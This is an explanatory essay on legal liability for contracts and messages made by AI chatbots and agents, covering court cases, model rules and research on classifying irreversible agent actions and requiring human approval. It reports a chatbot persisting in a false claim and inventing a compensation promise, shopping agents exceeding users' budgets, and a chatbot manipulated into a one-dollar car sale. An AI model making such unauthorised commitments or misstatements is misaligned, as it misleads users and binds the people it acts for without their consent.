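In June 2025 a man in China asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the chatbot described a campus that did not exist and kept repeating the claim when he objected. It then generated a sentence that City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay* translates as "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan". It also suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which he did, claiming 9,999 yuan from the developer.

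The court dismissed the claim. It announced on 29 December 2025 that the judgment had taken effect, although the lawyer Ivy Liang dates the dismissal to January 2026. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable* (2026), an account by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, the court had three reasons for holding that the compensation "promise" did not bind the developer:

- Under Chinese law an AI system is not a person and can't declare a legally binding intention of its own.
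- The chatbot was not the developer's agent, representative or messenger, and there was no evidence that the developer had used it to convey a decision to pay compensation.
- The user could not reasonably rely on such a statement as the developer's commitment, given how uncertain a chatbot's output is.

The court also considered whether the developer was at fault for the false information about the campus. It treated the chatbot as a service, so strict liability for defective products did not apply. The developer had displayed clear warnings and used the usual technical measures to improve accuracy, and the user had not shown that the error affected any later decision.

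| | Air Canada | Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|
| System | Chatbot for the airline's own customers | General-purpose chatbot |
| Statement in dispute | Passengers can claim a reduced fare after travelling | The user will receive 100,000 yuan if the information is wrong |
| Legal basis | Negligent misrepresentation | For the "promise", no legal personality and no authority to commit the developer; for the false information, no fault |
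| Was it reasonable to rely on the statement? | Yes | No |
| Loss | $650.88 | None shown |
| Outcome | Airline pays | Claim dismissed |

The two decisions conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to answer questions about its fares, so a customer had good reason to trust an answer about them. The Chinese developer offered a tool for finding information and writing text, and people would not expect such a company to let the tool promise users money during a conversation about universities. Both tribunals also agreed that a chatbot is not a separate legal person, which was part of the reason Air Canada was liable but helped the developer in Hangzhou.

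Liang reads the Hangzhou judgment broadly, as a ruling that AI can't act as an agent or representative. The King & Wood Mallesons account is more cautious and ties the finding to the circumstances of the case. The difference matters to a company that uses AI to buy and sell. The court found no evidence that the developer had used the chatbot to convey an intention to pay, but a firm that tells its AI agent to accept a quote comes much closer to doing so.

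### Tool or agent

UETA's official comments and the Model Law both treat an automated system as a tool. On this theory, the purchasing email is the firm's act, just as a letter from its printer would be, and the supplier does not have to ask what instructions the software had. A rival theory treats the AI agent more like an employee and applies the law of *agency*, which determines when one person can make commitments that bind another.

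Agency law distinguishes two kinds of authority. A firm's human buyer has *actual authority* to do what he reasonably believes the firm wants, based on what it has told or shown him. He has *apparent authority* if a supplier reasonably believes that he can act for the firm, and that belief comes from something the firm has said or done, not just from his own claim. If the firm gives him the title "purchasing manager" and pays for his orders month after month, it may be bound by his next order even if it has secretly told him to stop buying.

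Actual authority is hard to apply to software because it depends on what the agent believes. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions, and argue that the law should hold them to objective standards of behaviour. Instead of trying to determine a program's state of mind, a court could presume that the program intended the foreseeable results of its actions, or ask whether its conduct was reasonable. It would then hold the people and organisations that use the program to that standard. Ayres and Balkin were writing mainly about liability for harm, but a court applying an objective standard to the purchasing agent might ask what a reasonable human buyer would have understood from the same instructions.

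Apparent authority needs less adjustment because it depends on the firm's conduct and the supplier's beliefs, not on what happens inside the agent. The table compares the two theories in four situations.

| Situation | Tool theory | Agency theory |
|---|---|---|
| The manager told the agent to buy at up to €21, and it accepts €18 | The firm is bound | The firm is bound, by actual authority |
| The manager asked the agent only to compare quotes, but the firm has paid for its earlier orders from this supplier | The firm is bound | The firm is bound, by apparent authority |
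| The same, but the firm had told the supplier that only the manager can place orders | The acceptance is the firm's act, so the firm needs some other rule to escape | The firm is not bound |
| The agent opens a new email account and accepts a quote from a stranger, without the firm's knowledge | The acceptance is the firm's act, if the stranger can trace it | The firm is probably not bound, because it did nothing to suggest that the agent could buy |

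The theories usually lead to the same result in ordinary dealings between companies that know each other, but they differ when an agent does something its user gave the other side no reason to expect.

A court could apply agency law's test for apparent authority to an AI agent without treating software as a person. It would be borrowing the rule by analogy, so the formal objection that a program can't legally be an agent is not a great obstacle. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) quotes the traditional position behind that objection, that "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them", because a program can't hold rights or owe duties.

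A practical objection seems stronger. When a human buyer exceeds his authority and the firm is not bound, the supplier can usually claim its losses from him personally, but it can't claim anything from an AI agent. If the firm is not bound under the agency theory, a supplier that has already ordered steel may have nobody to claim from, unless it can show that the firm was careless. The firm can also prevent the problem much more easily than the supplier can, by testing the agent or limiting what it can send.

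The tool theory also has difficulty with knowledge. Agency law generally treats a company as knowing what its human buyer learns on the job, but a tool doesn't know anything. Suppose a supplier's quote comes with standard terms that only the AI agent has processed. Cripps' *Artificial acceptance* (2026) explains that a seller's terms bind a buyer only if the seller brings them sufficiently to the buyer's attention before the contract. It is unclear whether showing them to the buyer's software is enough. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* adds that when a shopping agent makes a purchase, the user's agreement may be spread over the original instruction, the saved settings, the agent's click and the payment, and it can be hard to tell which of these fixed the terms. A sensible answer would be that a company that sends software to read and accept terms has had the chance to see them, though this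 in effect borrows a rule from agency law.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In August 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit called an AI agent a tool in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. The case was about hacking law, but it raised the question of whether to attribute the agent's actions to its user or to the company that supplied it.

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots of the browser window to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome in the Amazon store. In November 2025, Amazon sued, partly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which penalises anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. It obtained an injunction in March 2026.

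According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the appeals court reasoned that only a person can "access" a computer under the act. The assistant was a tool, "however advanced", and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the *user* accessed Amazon through the browser and lifted the injunction.

Bristows' *Agentic AI* criticises this reasoning because the court attributed everything the assistant did to the user, even though the assistant could not have navigated Amazon without Perplexity's instructions. Wu objects that the result depended on where the software ran. Many newer agents run on their providers' computers, and the court did not decide whether the provider would be the one gaining access in those cases. Wu would ask whom the agent was acting for. On that test, a provider whose agent carries out the user's request would share the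 user's authorisation, but would lose it by using the session for its own purposes.

The ruling gives a merchant limited support for holding customers to purchases that their AI agents make, since it treats the customer as the person who acts. But the judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and they did not decide who is bound by a purchase. The test of whose errand it was would also leave a gap in contract cases. An agent that orders 4,000 valves instead of 400 is still running the firm's errand, so the test would not distinguish a mistaken order from a correct one.

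### The European Law Institute's proposals

The European Law Institute (ELI), which drafts model legislation, has proposed rules on when a person should not be bound. *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) announced 25 articles of model rules for consumers who use AI to make contracts. *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) explains that article 6 requires the supplier of a digital assistant to keep the consumer in control, for example by letting the consumer confirm a purchase or object to it. Article 22 limits how far the assistant's actions are attributed to the consumer if the assistant departs from reasonable expectations.

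At the webinar, the law professor Sophia Tang doubted that the institute's "tool" approach differed from agency theory, since the rules had several agent-like features. Article 22 supports her point, because it makes the consumer's responsibility depend on whether the assistant stayed within certain limits, much as agency law does. Tang also worried that the rules were unfair to traders, who can't predict when a customer's assistant will misbehave. But consumers can't test an AI agent as a company can, which is a fair reason to protect them more than the Model Law protects its users.

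The institute is now working with UNCITRAL on clauses that parties can put into their own contracts. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* gives March 2027 as the end of the project. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) completed a working draft for businesses, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, in May 2026, which the institute had not yet approved. Its basic rule is that each company bears the legal effects of what its own system does. The draft then offers four ways to deal with an "unexpected outcome", such as the order for 4,000 valves:

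| Option | Is the firm bound by the order? | What the firm has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | Nothing |
| B | Yes, unless the supplier agrees to let it go | Object promptly |
| C | No, unless it chooses to accept the order | Notify the supplier promptly of its choice |
| D | Only if it fails to object promptly | Notify the supplier promptly that it does not want to be bound |

Option A would let the firm stay silent for a week and watch the price of valves. If the price rose, it could take delivery, and if it fell, it could reveal that the order had been unexpected. Option B protects the supplier almost completely, because it can refuse. Option C requires notice but does not specify what happens if the firm gives none. Option D seems the fairest, because it lets the firm out of an unexpected order without leaving the supplier to guess whether it has a sale.

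How the parties define an unexpected outcome also matters. The draft offers three definitions: an action outside the limits in the contract, one the parties could not reasonably have expected, or one that departs from the settings the user chose. The third is risky for the other side. If the firm had told its agent to pay no more than €17, accepting €18 would count as unexpected, although the supplier would see nothing odd about it. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner reduce this risk with a separate term that requires each company's settings to match the limits in the contract.

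Such clauses bind only the companies that have agreed to them. A supplier that receives an acceptance from the AI agent of a firm it has never dealt with has to rely on the general law. Before buying any steel, the supplier could reduce the risk by asking a person at the firm to confirm the order.

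## Legal ways out of a mistaken message

Suppose the supplier offers valves at €18 each in any quantity up to 5,000. The firm wants 400, but its purchasing agent emails an acceptance for 4,000, and nobody on either side checks the order. Assume the email forms a contract and the law treats it as the firm's act. The firm now owes €72,000 instead of €7,200. To get out of the contract, it needs a rule that excuses its mistake, a right to cancel that doesn't depend on a mistake, or the supplier's agreement.

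### Why the other side's knowledge matters

Under the objective test of agreement, a party that alone makes a mistake in a contract (a *unilateral mistake*) is usually still bound by what it appeared to agree to. But the test protects the other party's reasonable understanding, so it does not help that party if it knew about the mistake.

In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), sellers offered Argentine hare skins at a price per pound when they meant a price per piece, and the buyer accepted. The English court found no contract because the buyer must have known that the offer was wrong, since the parties had earlier discussed prices per piece, as was customary in the trade.

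The mistake also has to concern a term of the contract. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought new oats that he believed were old. The sale would stand if the farmer knew only that the trainer believed this, but not if he knew the trainer thought the farmer was promising old oats. The firm therefore could not escape the contract by showing that it had overestimated how many valves it would need. A mistake in the number ordered would meet this requirement, because that number is a term.

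### Printers for $66

On 8 January 2003, an employee of a company related to the Singapore retailer Digilandmall accidentally changed the online price of a laser printer from S$3,854 to S$66 while working on a training template. The retailer noticed five days later, after 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers. Six friends had ordered 1,606 of them, worth about S$6.2 million at the usual price. The friends sued when Digilandmall refused to deliver.

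The buyers' own messages damaged their case in *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2005), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal. When a friend told the first buyer that the price was probably a mistake, he replied that he hoped the company had not noticed yet, and said he would buy as many printers as he could. Others looked up the normal price before ordering, and one of them ordered 760 printers. The courts did not believe that the buyers had suspected nothing, and Digilandmall won.

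The Singapore Court of Appeal distinguished two situations:

- If the buyer actually knew of a fundamental mistake about a term, the contract is void, as if it had never existed. A buyer who has a real reason to suspect a mistake and deliberately avoids asking counts as knowing.
- If the buyer did not know but should have, the contract is valid at first. A court may set it aside under *equity*, a more flexible body of rules, but only if the buyer also behaved improperly, for example by keeping quiet about a suspicion.

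The difference matters to outsiders, such as someone who innocently buys one of the printers from the first buyer. Nobody can acquire rights under a void contract, but a court using equity can protect that person. The seller's own carelessness weakens its case in equity but does not automatically rule out relief.

Similar reasoning would probably defeat a claim by a customer who tricks a chatbot. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, describes an American who got a car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a new car for a dollar. He could hardly argue that he thought the dealer meant to sell at that price.

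### Ether at 250 times the market price

Deciding what a party knew is harder when computers on both sides made the contract. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and its own software placed most of the orders that kept trading going. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this software, so it stopped placing new orders. Within a week, few orders were left. The exchange's system calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, a digital currency, might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

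B2C2, a trading company, offered the best price available. Its software normally based prices on other orders on the exchange. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether for times when there were too few orders. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. It would have received about 12 bitcoin at the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

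In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. Under Quoine's terms, a completed trade was "irreversible". Quoine had also warned on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the judges held that this warning was not part of the contract.

The majority found no mistake about a term. Both programs had worked as designed, and the customers' only mistake was assuming that the exchange would function properly. In case they were wrong about this, the judges also considered what B2C2 knew, by examining what Boonen, the programmer, knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of that.

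They accepted the trial judge's finding that he had not. Boonen had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Because the period extended up to the trades, a trader who discovered a fault and left the program running to profit from it could not claim ignorance. Boonen learned of the trades only the next morning, after the contracts had been formed, when he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

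Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades in equity. He asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market, and Boonen's email showed what that was. Mance, who described computers as "outworkers, not overlords", objected that the majority's test required a programmer to foresee that *every* trade at a certain price would be a mistake, and ignored what had happened in the market that night.

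The majority replied that the traders had chosen to let programs make their contracts and had not bargained for a right to review the results. That is a good reason to enforce ordinary bad trades, but a weaker one when both sides can see immediately that the exchange has malfunctioned. Mance's approach needs a time limit, however. B2C2's software had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin on other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Nobody argued that these sales prevented a reversal, but similar sales might in another case.

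The decision is hard to apply directly to AI agents. Both programs in *Quoine* were deterministic, so they always produced the same output from the same input. A language model's output can vary, and no programmer chose the figure of 4,000 valves. If the supplier also used an AI agent, a court might examine what the people supervising it knew. It is unclear how a court would rule if that agent logged "4,000 looks like a typing error" but processed the order anyway, and nobody read the log.

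The supplier could also use *Quoine* to argue that the firm was mistaken only about how well its agent would work. The firm could reasonably answer that the programs in *Quoine* followed their instructions, whereas its purchasing agent agreed to a quantity the firm had never wanted.

### Errors made with someone else's machine

Some laws have special rules for electronic errors. The table compares section 10 of UETA with article 14 of the Electronic Communications Convention and the Code of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents* (2000).

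| Rule | Whom it protects | Main conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UETA, section 10 | An individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent | The system gave no chance to prevent or correct the error; the individual reports it promptly, tries to return anything received and has not benefited from it | The individual can avoid the effect of the mistaken message |
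| Convention, article 14 | A person who makes an input error in another party's automated system, or the company that person acts for | The system gave no chance to correct the error; the person or company reports it as soon as possible and has not materially benefited | The person or company can withdraw the part that contains the error |
| Virginia | A party to a contract formed by two electronic agents | The agents' operations resulted from "fraud, electronic mistake, or the like" | A court may grant appropriate relief |

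The UETA and Convention rules protect people from badly designed ordering systems. Suppose the firm's manager types 4,000 instead of 400 on the supplier's website, and the site accepts the order without letting her check it. The rules can help her because the supplier could easily have added a confirmation page. They would not help her if the site had such a page and she clicked "confirm" without reading it.

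These rules do not help the firm when its own agent gets the number wrong, because no person made an error in the supplier's system. Even if the manager mistyped the number in her instructions, she did so in the firm's system, where the supplier had no chance to show her a confirmation page.

Another rule in Section 10 could help the firm if it planned ahead. Suppose the two companies agree that the supplier will send the quantity back for confirmation whenever an order exceeds 1,000 units. If the firm follows the procedure but the supplier skips a check that would have revealed the error, the firm can avoid the order.

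Virginia's rule does not require a human error, so it looks more promising for AI agents. But it allows relief only when electronic agents act on both sides, so it would not apply if a sales manager handled the firm's email. It is also part of an act that covers "computer information", such as software licences, and not an order for valves. The Code of Virginia section does not define an electronic mistake or specify whether the other side must have known about it.

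### Article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law

The Model Law's optional article 8 deals directly with errors by a party's own system. UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of what its system does. The supplier loses the right to rely on the order only if three conditions hold:

1. the parties have not agreed on a different rule;
2. the firm could not reasonably have expected the order;
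3. the supplier knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the firm did not expect it.

The first condition lets the companies decide who bears the risk. They could agree, for example, that the firm must pay for everything its agent orders. Article 8 also preserves trading platforms' rules for reversing mistaken trades. Quoine failed to include such rules in its contract.

A court decides objectively what the firm could have expected at the time of the order. It can consider the contract's purpose, the type of transaction and the parties' earlier dealings. During the drafting, participants described an unexpected action as one that would have led the party to refuse the contract or insist on fundamentally different terms. An order for 4,000 valves would probably count as unexpected, but one for 410 probably would not. The firm's case would be weaker if its agent had added an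 extra zero twice in the previous month.

Gilbert + Tobin objects that reasonableness is an uncertain standard, especially for AI, where "the unexpected is to be expected". A supplier could argue that no mistake is unexpected because everyone knows AI agents make them, which would make article 8 almost useless for the systems it was mainly written for. A better reading is to ask whether the firm could have expected this kind of order, given how it had tested and instructed the agent.

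The condition about the supplier's knowledge is easier to meet than the Singapore rules because the firm only has to show that the supplier should have realised that the firm did not expect the order, not that the supplier behaved improperly. But UNCITRAL does not specify when the supplier must have known this. If a court counted what the supplier learned the next morning, article 8 could lead to results like the one Mance wanted in *Quoine*. If the court considered only the time when the contract was made, the results would be closer to the majority's.

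If all three conditions hold, the supplier cannot enforce the order for 4,000 valves. Article 8 does not turn it into an order for 400, so the firm may have to order again.

### What the supplier knew and what it has spent

The table applies the Singapore rules and article 8 to the firm's mistaken order.

| Situation | Singapore rules | Article 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's manager had told the supplier by phone that morning that she wanted 400 valves | The firm is not bound to buy 4,000 | The firm is not bound to buy 4,000 |
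| The firm's last twelve orders were for about 400, but nobody at the supplier noticed the difference | The firm is bound, because the supplier did nothing improper | The firm is probably not bound |
| The firm is a new customer, and other customers often order 4,000 | The firm is bound | The firm is bound |
| The supplier's deterministic software processes the order overnight, and the sales manager sees the next morning that it must be wrong | The firm is probably bound, following the majority in *Quoine* | It depends on when the supplier had to know |

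In the case of the phone call, the supplier might not have known about the mistake when the contract began, because an emailed acceptance can take effect before anyone reads it. A court could still reach the same result through the objective test. A reasonable supplier that had just heard the firm wanted 400 valves would not take the email as a genuine agreement to buy 4,000.

What the supplier has spent usually affects how much the firm owes more than whether it is bound. Suppose the firm is bound but refuses to take the extra 3,600 valves. Each would cost €14 to make, and the supplier has no other buyer for them. If the supplier has spent nothing on them, it loses its profit of €4 per valve:

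> 3,600 × €4 = €14,400

If the supplier has already spent €20,000 on steel that it cannot use or resell, its loss rises to €34,400. Courts generally do not compensate a supplier for losses it could reasonably have avoided, so the supplier would have difficulty claiming for steel bought after the firm had clearly refused the valves. The firm can therefore save a lot of money by contacting the supplier as soon as it notices the error.

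Article 8 makes no specific exception for money already spent. If the supplier should have noticed that the order was unusual but bought €20,000 worth of steel anyway, it could lose both the contract and the money. Under the article, however, courts must consider all the circumstances, and other rules still apply, so the supplier might still claim that the firm was negligent.

### Cancelling without proving a mistake

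A consumer whose AI agent buys the wrong thing may have a simpler remedy. In the European Union, consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. For goods, the period runs from delivery. The consumer returns the goods, usually at their own expense, and gets a refund. Exceptions include goods made to order and hotel bookings for particular dates. The United States has no such general right for online shopping, but airlines there must let passengers hold a fare or cancel without charge for 24 hours if they book at least a week before the flight.

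These rights could help people who let agents shop for them. Gilbert + Tobin describes a study in which agents searching for a phone bought one substantially over the user's maximum budget 10% of the time, and nearly 20% of the time when the budget was mid-range. A European consumer could return the phone without showing what the agent had done wrong. The purchasing firm cannot use these rights because it is a business.

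The firm can still ask the supplier to release it from all or part of the order. It doesn't need to prove that it made a mistake, though an honest explanation may help. If the supplier has spent nothing and can easily find other buyers, it may agree without asking for anything in return, to keep a good customer. Otherwise the firm might offer to pay the supplier's lost profit of €14,400, or to take the other 3,600 valves over several years. The companies should put the release in writing. In English law, if the supplier has already delivered everything, its promise to forgive the remaining debt is generally binding only if the firm gives something in return or the supplier makes the promise in a deed.

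### Who should bear the loss

The main argument for holding the firm to its order is that the supplier may have relied on it. The firm can also reduce the risk of mistaken orders by requiring a manager to approve any order above €10,000. If it could cancel an order whenever its agent made a mistake, it would have less reason to take such precautions.

Another argument, which Gilbert + Tobin quotes from a writer called Oliver, is that anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts makes an open offer to accept whatever terms the program proposes. This avoids having to work out what the program intended. But it would also bind a firm to buy 4,000 valves from a supplier that knows the firm wants 400, even though that supplier has no reason to think the firm has offered to buy 4,000.

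One argument for relief is that these systems are unpredictable. Even a careful firm cannot test its agent on every email it might receive. Mance pointed out that a system may also fail through no one's fault, for example if a mouse eats through a cable. But unpredictability alone is a weak reason to make the supplier pay, since the firm chose to use the agent and the supplier knows even less about how it works.

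A better reason not to enforce obvious mistakes is that doing so would encourage opportunism. Suppliers would have an incentive to look for agents that make such mistakes, or to word their quotes confusingly. A supplier that notices an extra zero can also prevent the whole loss with a short email, while the firm may not yet know that anything is wrong. These points support the result in the printer case, which *Law, Fairness and Economics* defends as fair and economically sound.

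The case is harder when the supplier should have noticed the mistake but did not. Granting relief would encourage suppliers to question strange orders, but would also make genuine but unusual orders riskier to accept. A sensible compromise would release the firm from the extra 3,600 valves but make it pay for any steel the supplier had bought for them before the firm objected.

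## How AI agents' messages are classed as irreversible

The firm could avoid most disputes over mistaken orders by having a person check each email before the agent sends it, but an agent saves little work if a manager has to approve everything it does. Developers and regulators therefore sort agents' actions into classes, often by how easily someone could undo them, and ask for approval only for some classes. They disagree about which class a sent message belongs in.

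### How often agents do something irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives an estimate. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from developers' use of its Claude models, and had Claude assess them. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, "such as sending an email to a customer":

> 998,481 × 0.008 ≈ 8,000

The 0.8% figure is rounded, so the true count could be between about 7,500 and 8,500. That count includes every kind of irreversible action, not just messages.

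Privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from reading the underlying data, so the estimate depends heavily on Claude's judgement. Claude would count few emails as irreversible if it applied Zhai and colleagues' view that a correction compensates for a sent email, but it would count every email to an outsider if it applied Waghmare and Sufi's view.

Anthropic also could not link the calls into whole sessions. Claude could see the instructions and conversation around a call, but not the combined effect of a series of calls. Some calls may have come from tests with no real customer.

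The sampling matters most for messages. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and Anthropic acknowledges that its method overrepresents such work, because a programming agent may edit the same files again and again. If an agent makes 199 edits and then emails a customer once, only 0.5% of its calls are irreversible, even though the job ended with an email that nobody can unsend.

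Agents have far more irreversible tools than this low share suggests. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 collections and classed 115 as irreversible, which is 21% of all the tools and 57% of the 203 that change anything. They counted the tools available to agents, while Anthropic counted the actions agents took, which were mostly reading and editing.

Anthropic found that 73% of all calls appeared to involve a person in some way, but considers such estimates upper bounds because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. The figure does not measure how often a person checked the irreversible calls. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic expected agents to spread into riskier work.

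### Where published schemes put a sent message

In January 2026, Singapore's government launched guidance for companies that use agents, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The May version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) by the country's digital regulator, IMDA, advises companies to consider whether they can easily reverse an agent's changes. It contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can reschedule after a mistake, with one that emails people outside the company. It adds that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers obligations, for example by making a contract.

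Few technical schemes mention obligations, so this is a useful addition. But in its advice on human approval, IMDA lists "sending communications" as irreversible, alongside permanently deleting data and making payments. Read literally, this includes a lunch reminder to a colleague. It also fits poorly with the example about meetings, because rescheduling a meeting usually means messaging everyone invited, and some of them may already have bought train tickets. In such cases, Waghmare and Sufi class an action by its main change and disregard notifications that accompany it, though they admit that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

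One of IMDA's case studies instead treats some messages as reversible. The software company Dayos uses an agent to handle internal requests for technical help, and it classes 60% of them as low in severity and "fully reversible", including password resets and questions about the status of a request. Yet the agent's answer to a status question is a message that someone will read and may act on. The classification is probably acceptable for Dayos, since a colleague who gets a wrong answer can ask again, but it is based more on how minor the mistake is than on whether anyone can undo it.

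*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes just two classes for the software that runs an agent. An action is irreversible if that software cannot restore the earlier state alone, so sending an email and posting publicly both qualify. *POLAR* uses scores from 0 to 1. If one action compensates for another, the score is:

> φ = *w*ₐ × (1 − *w*_loss)

Here *w*ₐ is the weight of the recorded link between the two actions, and *w*_loss represents the loss that the compensation does not recover. For example, with weights of 1 and 0.2, a booking that the user can cancel for a fee would score 0.8. An action marked as having an external side effect scores 0. A mistaken email that can be followed by a correction might therefore score fairly high or 0, depending on which label someone gave it.

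Some products put sending and editing in the same class. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes Work, an agent that connects to a company's other software. Its tools are either "read-only" or "interactive", and the interactive ones include any that create, change, send, post or delete. By default, Work asks before sending an email or changing a shared file. Mistral warns that the stop button may not work in time, and that users should consider an action done once it has reached the outside system.

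*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes. Drafting an email for a person is "fully reversible", while filing a report with a regulator is irreversible "with legal effect". The class depends partly on what a text is for, so the same words could move from the first class to the second when the agent submits them.

OpenAI (2025) describes mistakes by their consequences in the October version of its Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior. One example is sharing false and damaging information about a person, which social media may then amplify. Under the rules, models should limit side effects and ask the user when an action depends on a guess about what they want. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI similarly expects agents to fill in missing details while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". Such rules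 can cover cases that a list of tools would miss, but the model has to judge what the side effects will be.

### Should the tool or the message decide?

A firm that classes actions by tool can decide before the agent starts which ones to treat as irreversible. It can require approval for every use of the email tool, and ordinary software can enforce this however the agent interprets its instructions. IMDA recommends such built-in limits over written instructions for riskier actions. Zhai and colleagues define a "reversibility ratio" between 0 and 1 for a whole task, which depends on the tools available and is known before work begins.

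The labels still require judgement. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools that he and Waghmare had labelled with AI assistance. He rated 148 of them, mostly by approving a rating that an AI system had proposed. Only 75 ratings matched the original label, and 67 were higher. Part of the difference came from assumptions about who might observe a change.

Developers can also label their own tools, for example as only reading data. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own classes. Of the 98 tools that they considered irreversible and could compare, 25 landed in a lower class based on the developers' labels, including ten in the class for actions with no effect. Neither set of labels is known to be correct, but a firm that relied on either without checking could let an agent send messages unsupervised. Wrong labels caused mistaken emails in tests of Atomix.

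Even when tools are labeled correctly, it is hard to tell from a tool's name what a particular use of it will do. The purchasing agent would use the same tool to remind a colleague about a meeting and to buy 4,000 valves. If the manager has to approve both, she may stop reading closely. To detect this, IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change what an agent proposes, since a very low rate may mean that they approve everything. Users of Work can also choose "Always allow" for a function. Someone who does this after approving several reminders has also approved any acceptance the agent sends later in that session.

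People tend to require approval less often as they gain experience. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people can supervise an agent by watching and stepping in, and advises against laws that would require approval for every action. This seems right for code, which a programmer can test and restore, but it is less convincing for email, because the message may already have been sent by the time someone steps in.

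Classing each message by what it does would let reminders through and stop the order for valves, but someone or something has to interpret the message. *POLAR* compares its own method with a language model that sees the tool's name and arguments and answers "REVERSIBLE" or "IRREVERSIBLE". This model can read the text of an email, which is one of the arguments. It might recognise that "We accept your quote" makes a contract but miss that "Looks good" does too, because that can depend on earlier messages, as in the thumbs-up case. A model that judged its own emails might also repeat any misunderstanding that led it to write them.

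A rule can take some context into account without interpreting the text. Once an agent has read any data, Waghmare and Sufi's "session guard" treats every tool that could send data out as irreversible, unless all the destinations are on an approved list. They applied it to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. The guard would have required approval before that action in all 29, while a simpler rule that separated reading from writing would have done so in 18. The guard covered the other 11 only because it treats visiting a web page as a possible way to leak data.

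The guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times in 1,209 ordinary runs, only nine more requests than under the simpler rule. That is still about three requests for every two runs, and the guard cannot distinguish a reminder from an acceptance.

A firm could reduce the number of requests by exempting only messages whose form it has fixed in advance. Waghmare and Sufi similarly recommend, for other tools, that a rule lowering an action's class identify a narrow, safe form, not just the absence of worrying words. For reminders, the agent might be allowed to fill in only the time and place in a standard text and send it only to people already invited. Software could check this without understanding the message. Every other message would wait for a manager to review it, perhaps with a language model's note on what it appears to commit the firm to. The manager would still see the message if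 the model missed an acceptance.

### Five messages compared

The table combines law and research on corrections, promises, contracts and confidentiality, and applies them to five messages an agent could send with one email tool. Nobody has tested it as a way of classing messages.

| Message | What becomes fixed | When | Who can undo it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder: "We meet at 3 p.m. tomorrow" | What the reader expects | When someone reads it and plans around it | The sender, by correcting a mistake before people act | If the time was wrong, perhaps a wasted journey |
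| Factual answer: "These valves can take this pressure" | What the reader believes; possibly the sender's liability if the answer is wrong | The belief on reading, a loss once the reader acts | The sender can withdraw the answer, but not what the reader has done because of it | Some influence on the reader's thinking, and any loss |
| Acceptance: "We accept your quote" | A contract, if there was an offer to accept | On sending or on arrival, often before anyone reads it | The sender only before it takes effect; later the recipient by agreement, or a court in limited cases | What the recipient has spent, and what the acceptance revealed |
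| Promise: "The deposit will reach you on Friday" | A duty to pay on Friday | Once the recipient takes it in, or earlier on some theories | The recipient, by releasing the sender | Plans already made, and perhaps less trust |
| Confidential attachment: the lawyer's memo | The recipient's knowledge; possibly the loss of privilege | The copy exists on arrival, the knowledge on reading | Nobody can undo the knowledge; the recipient or a court can limit copying and use | What people remember, and copies nobody has found |

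The sender can still partly fix the effects of a wrong reminder or answer, so a quick correction helps most in those rows. Air Canada could have corrected its chatbot's answer before Moffatt bought his tickets. A second email usually comes too late to cancel an acceptance. A check before sending is therefore more useful for the last three messages than for the first two.

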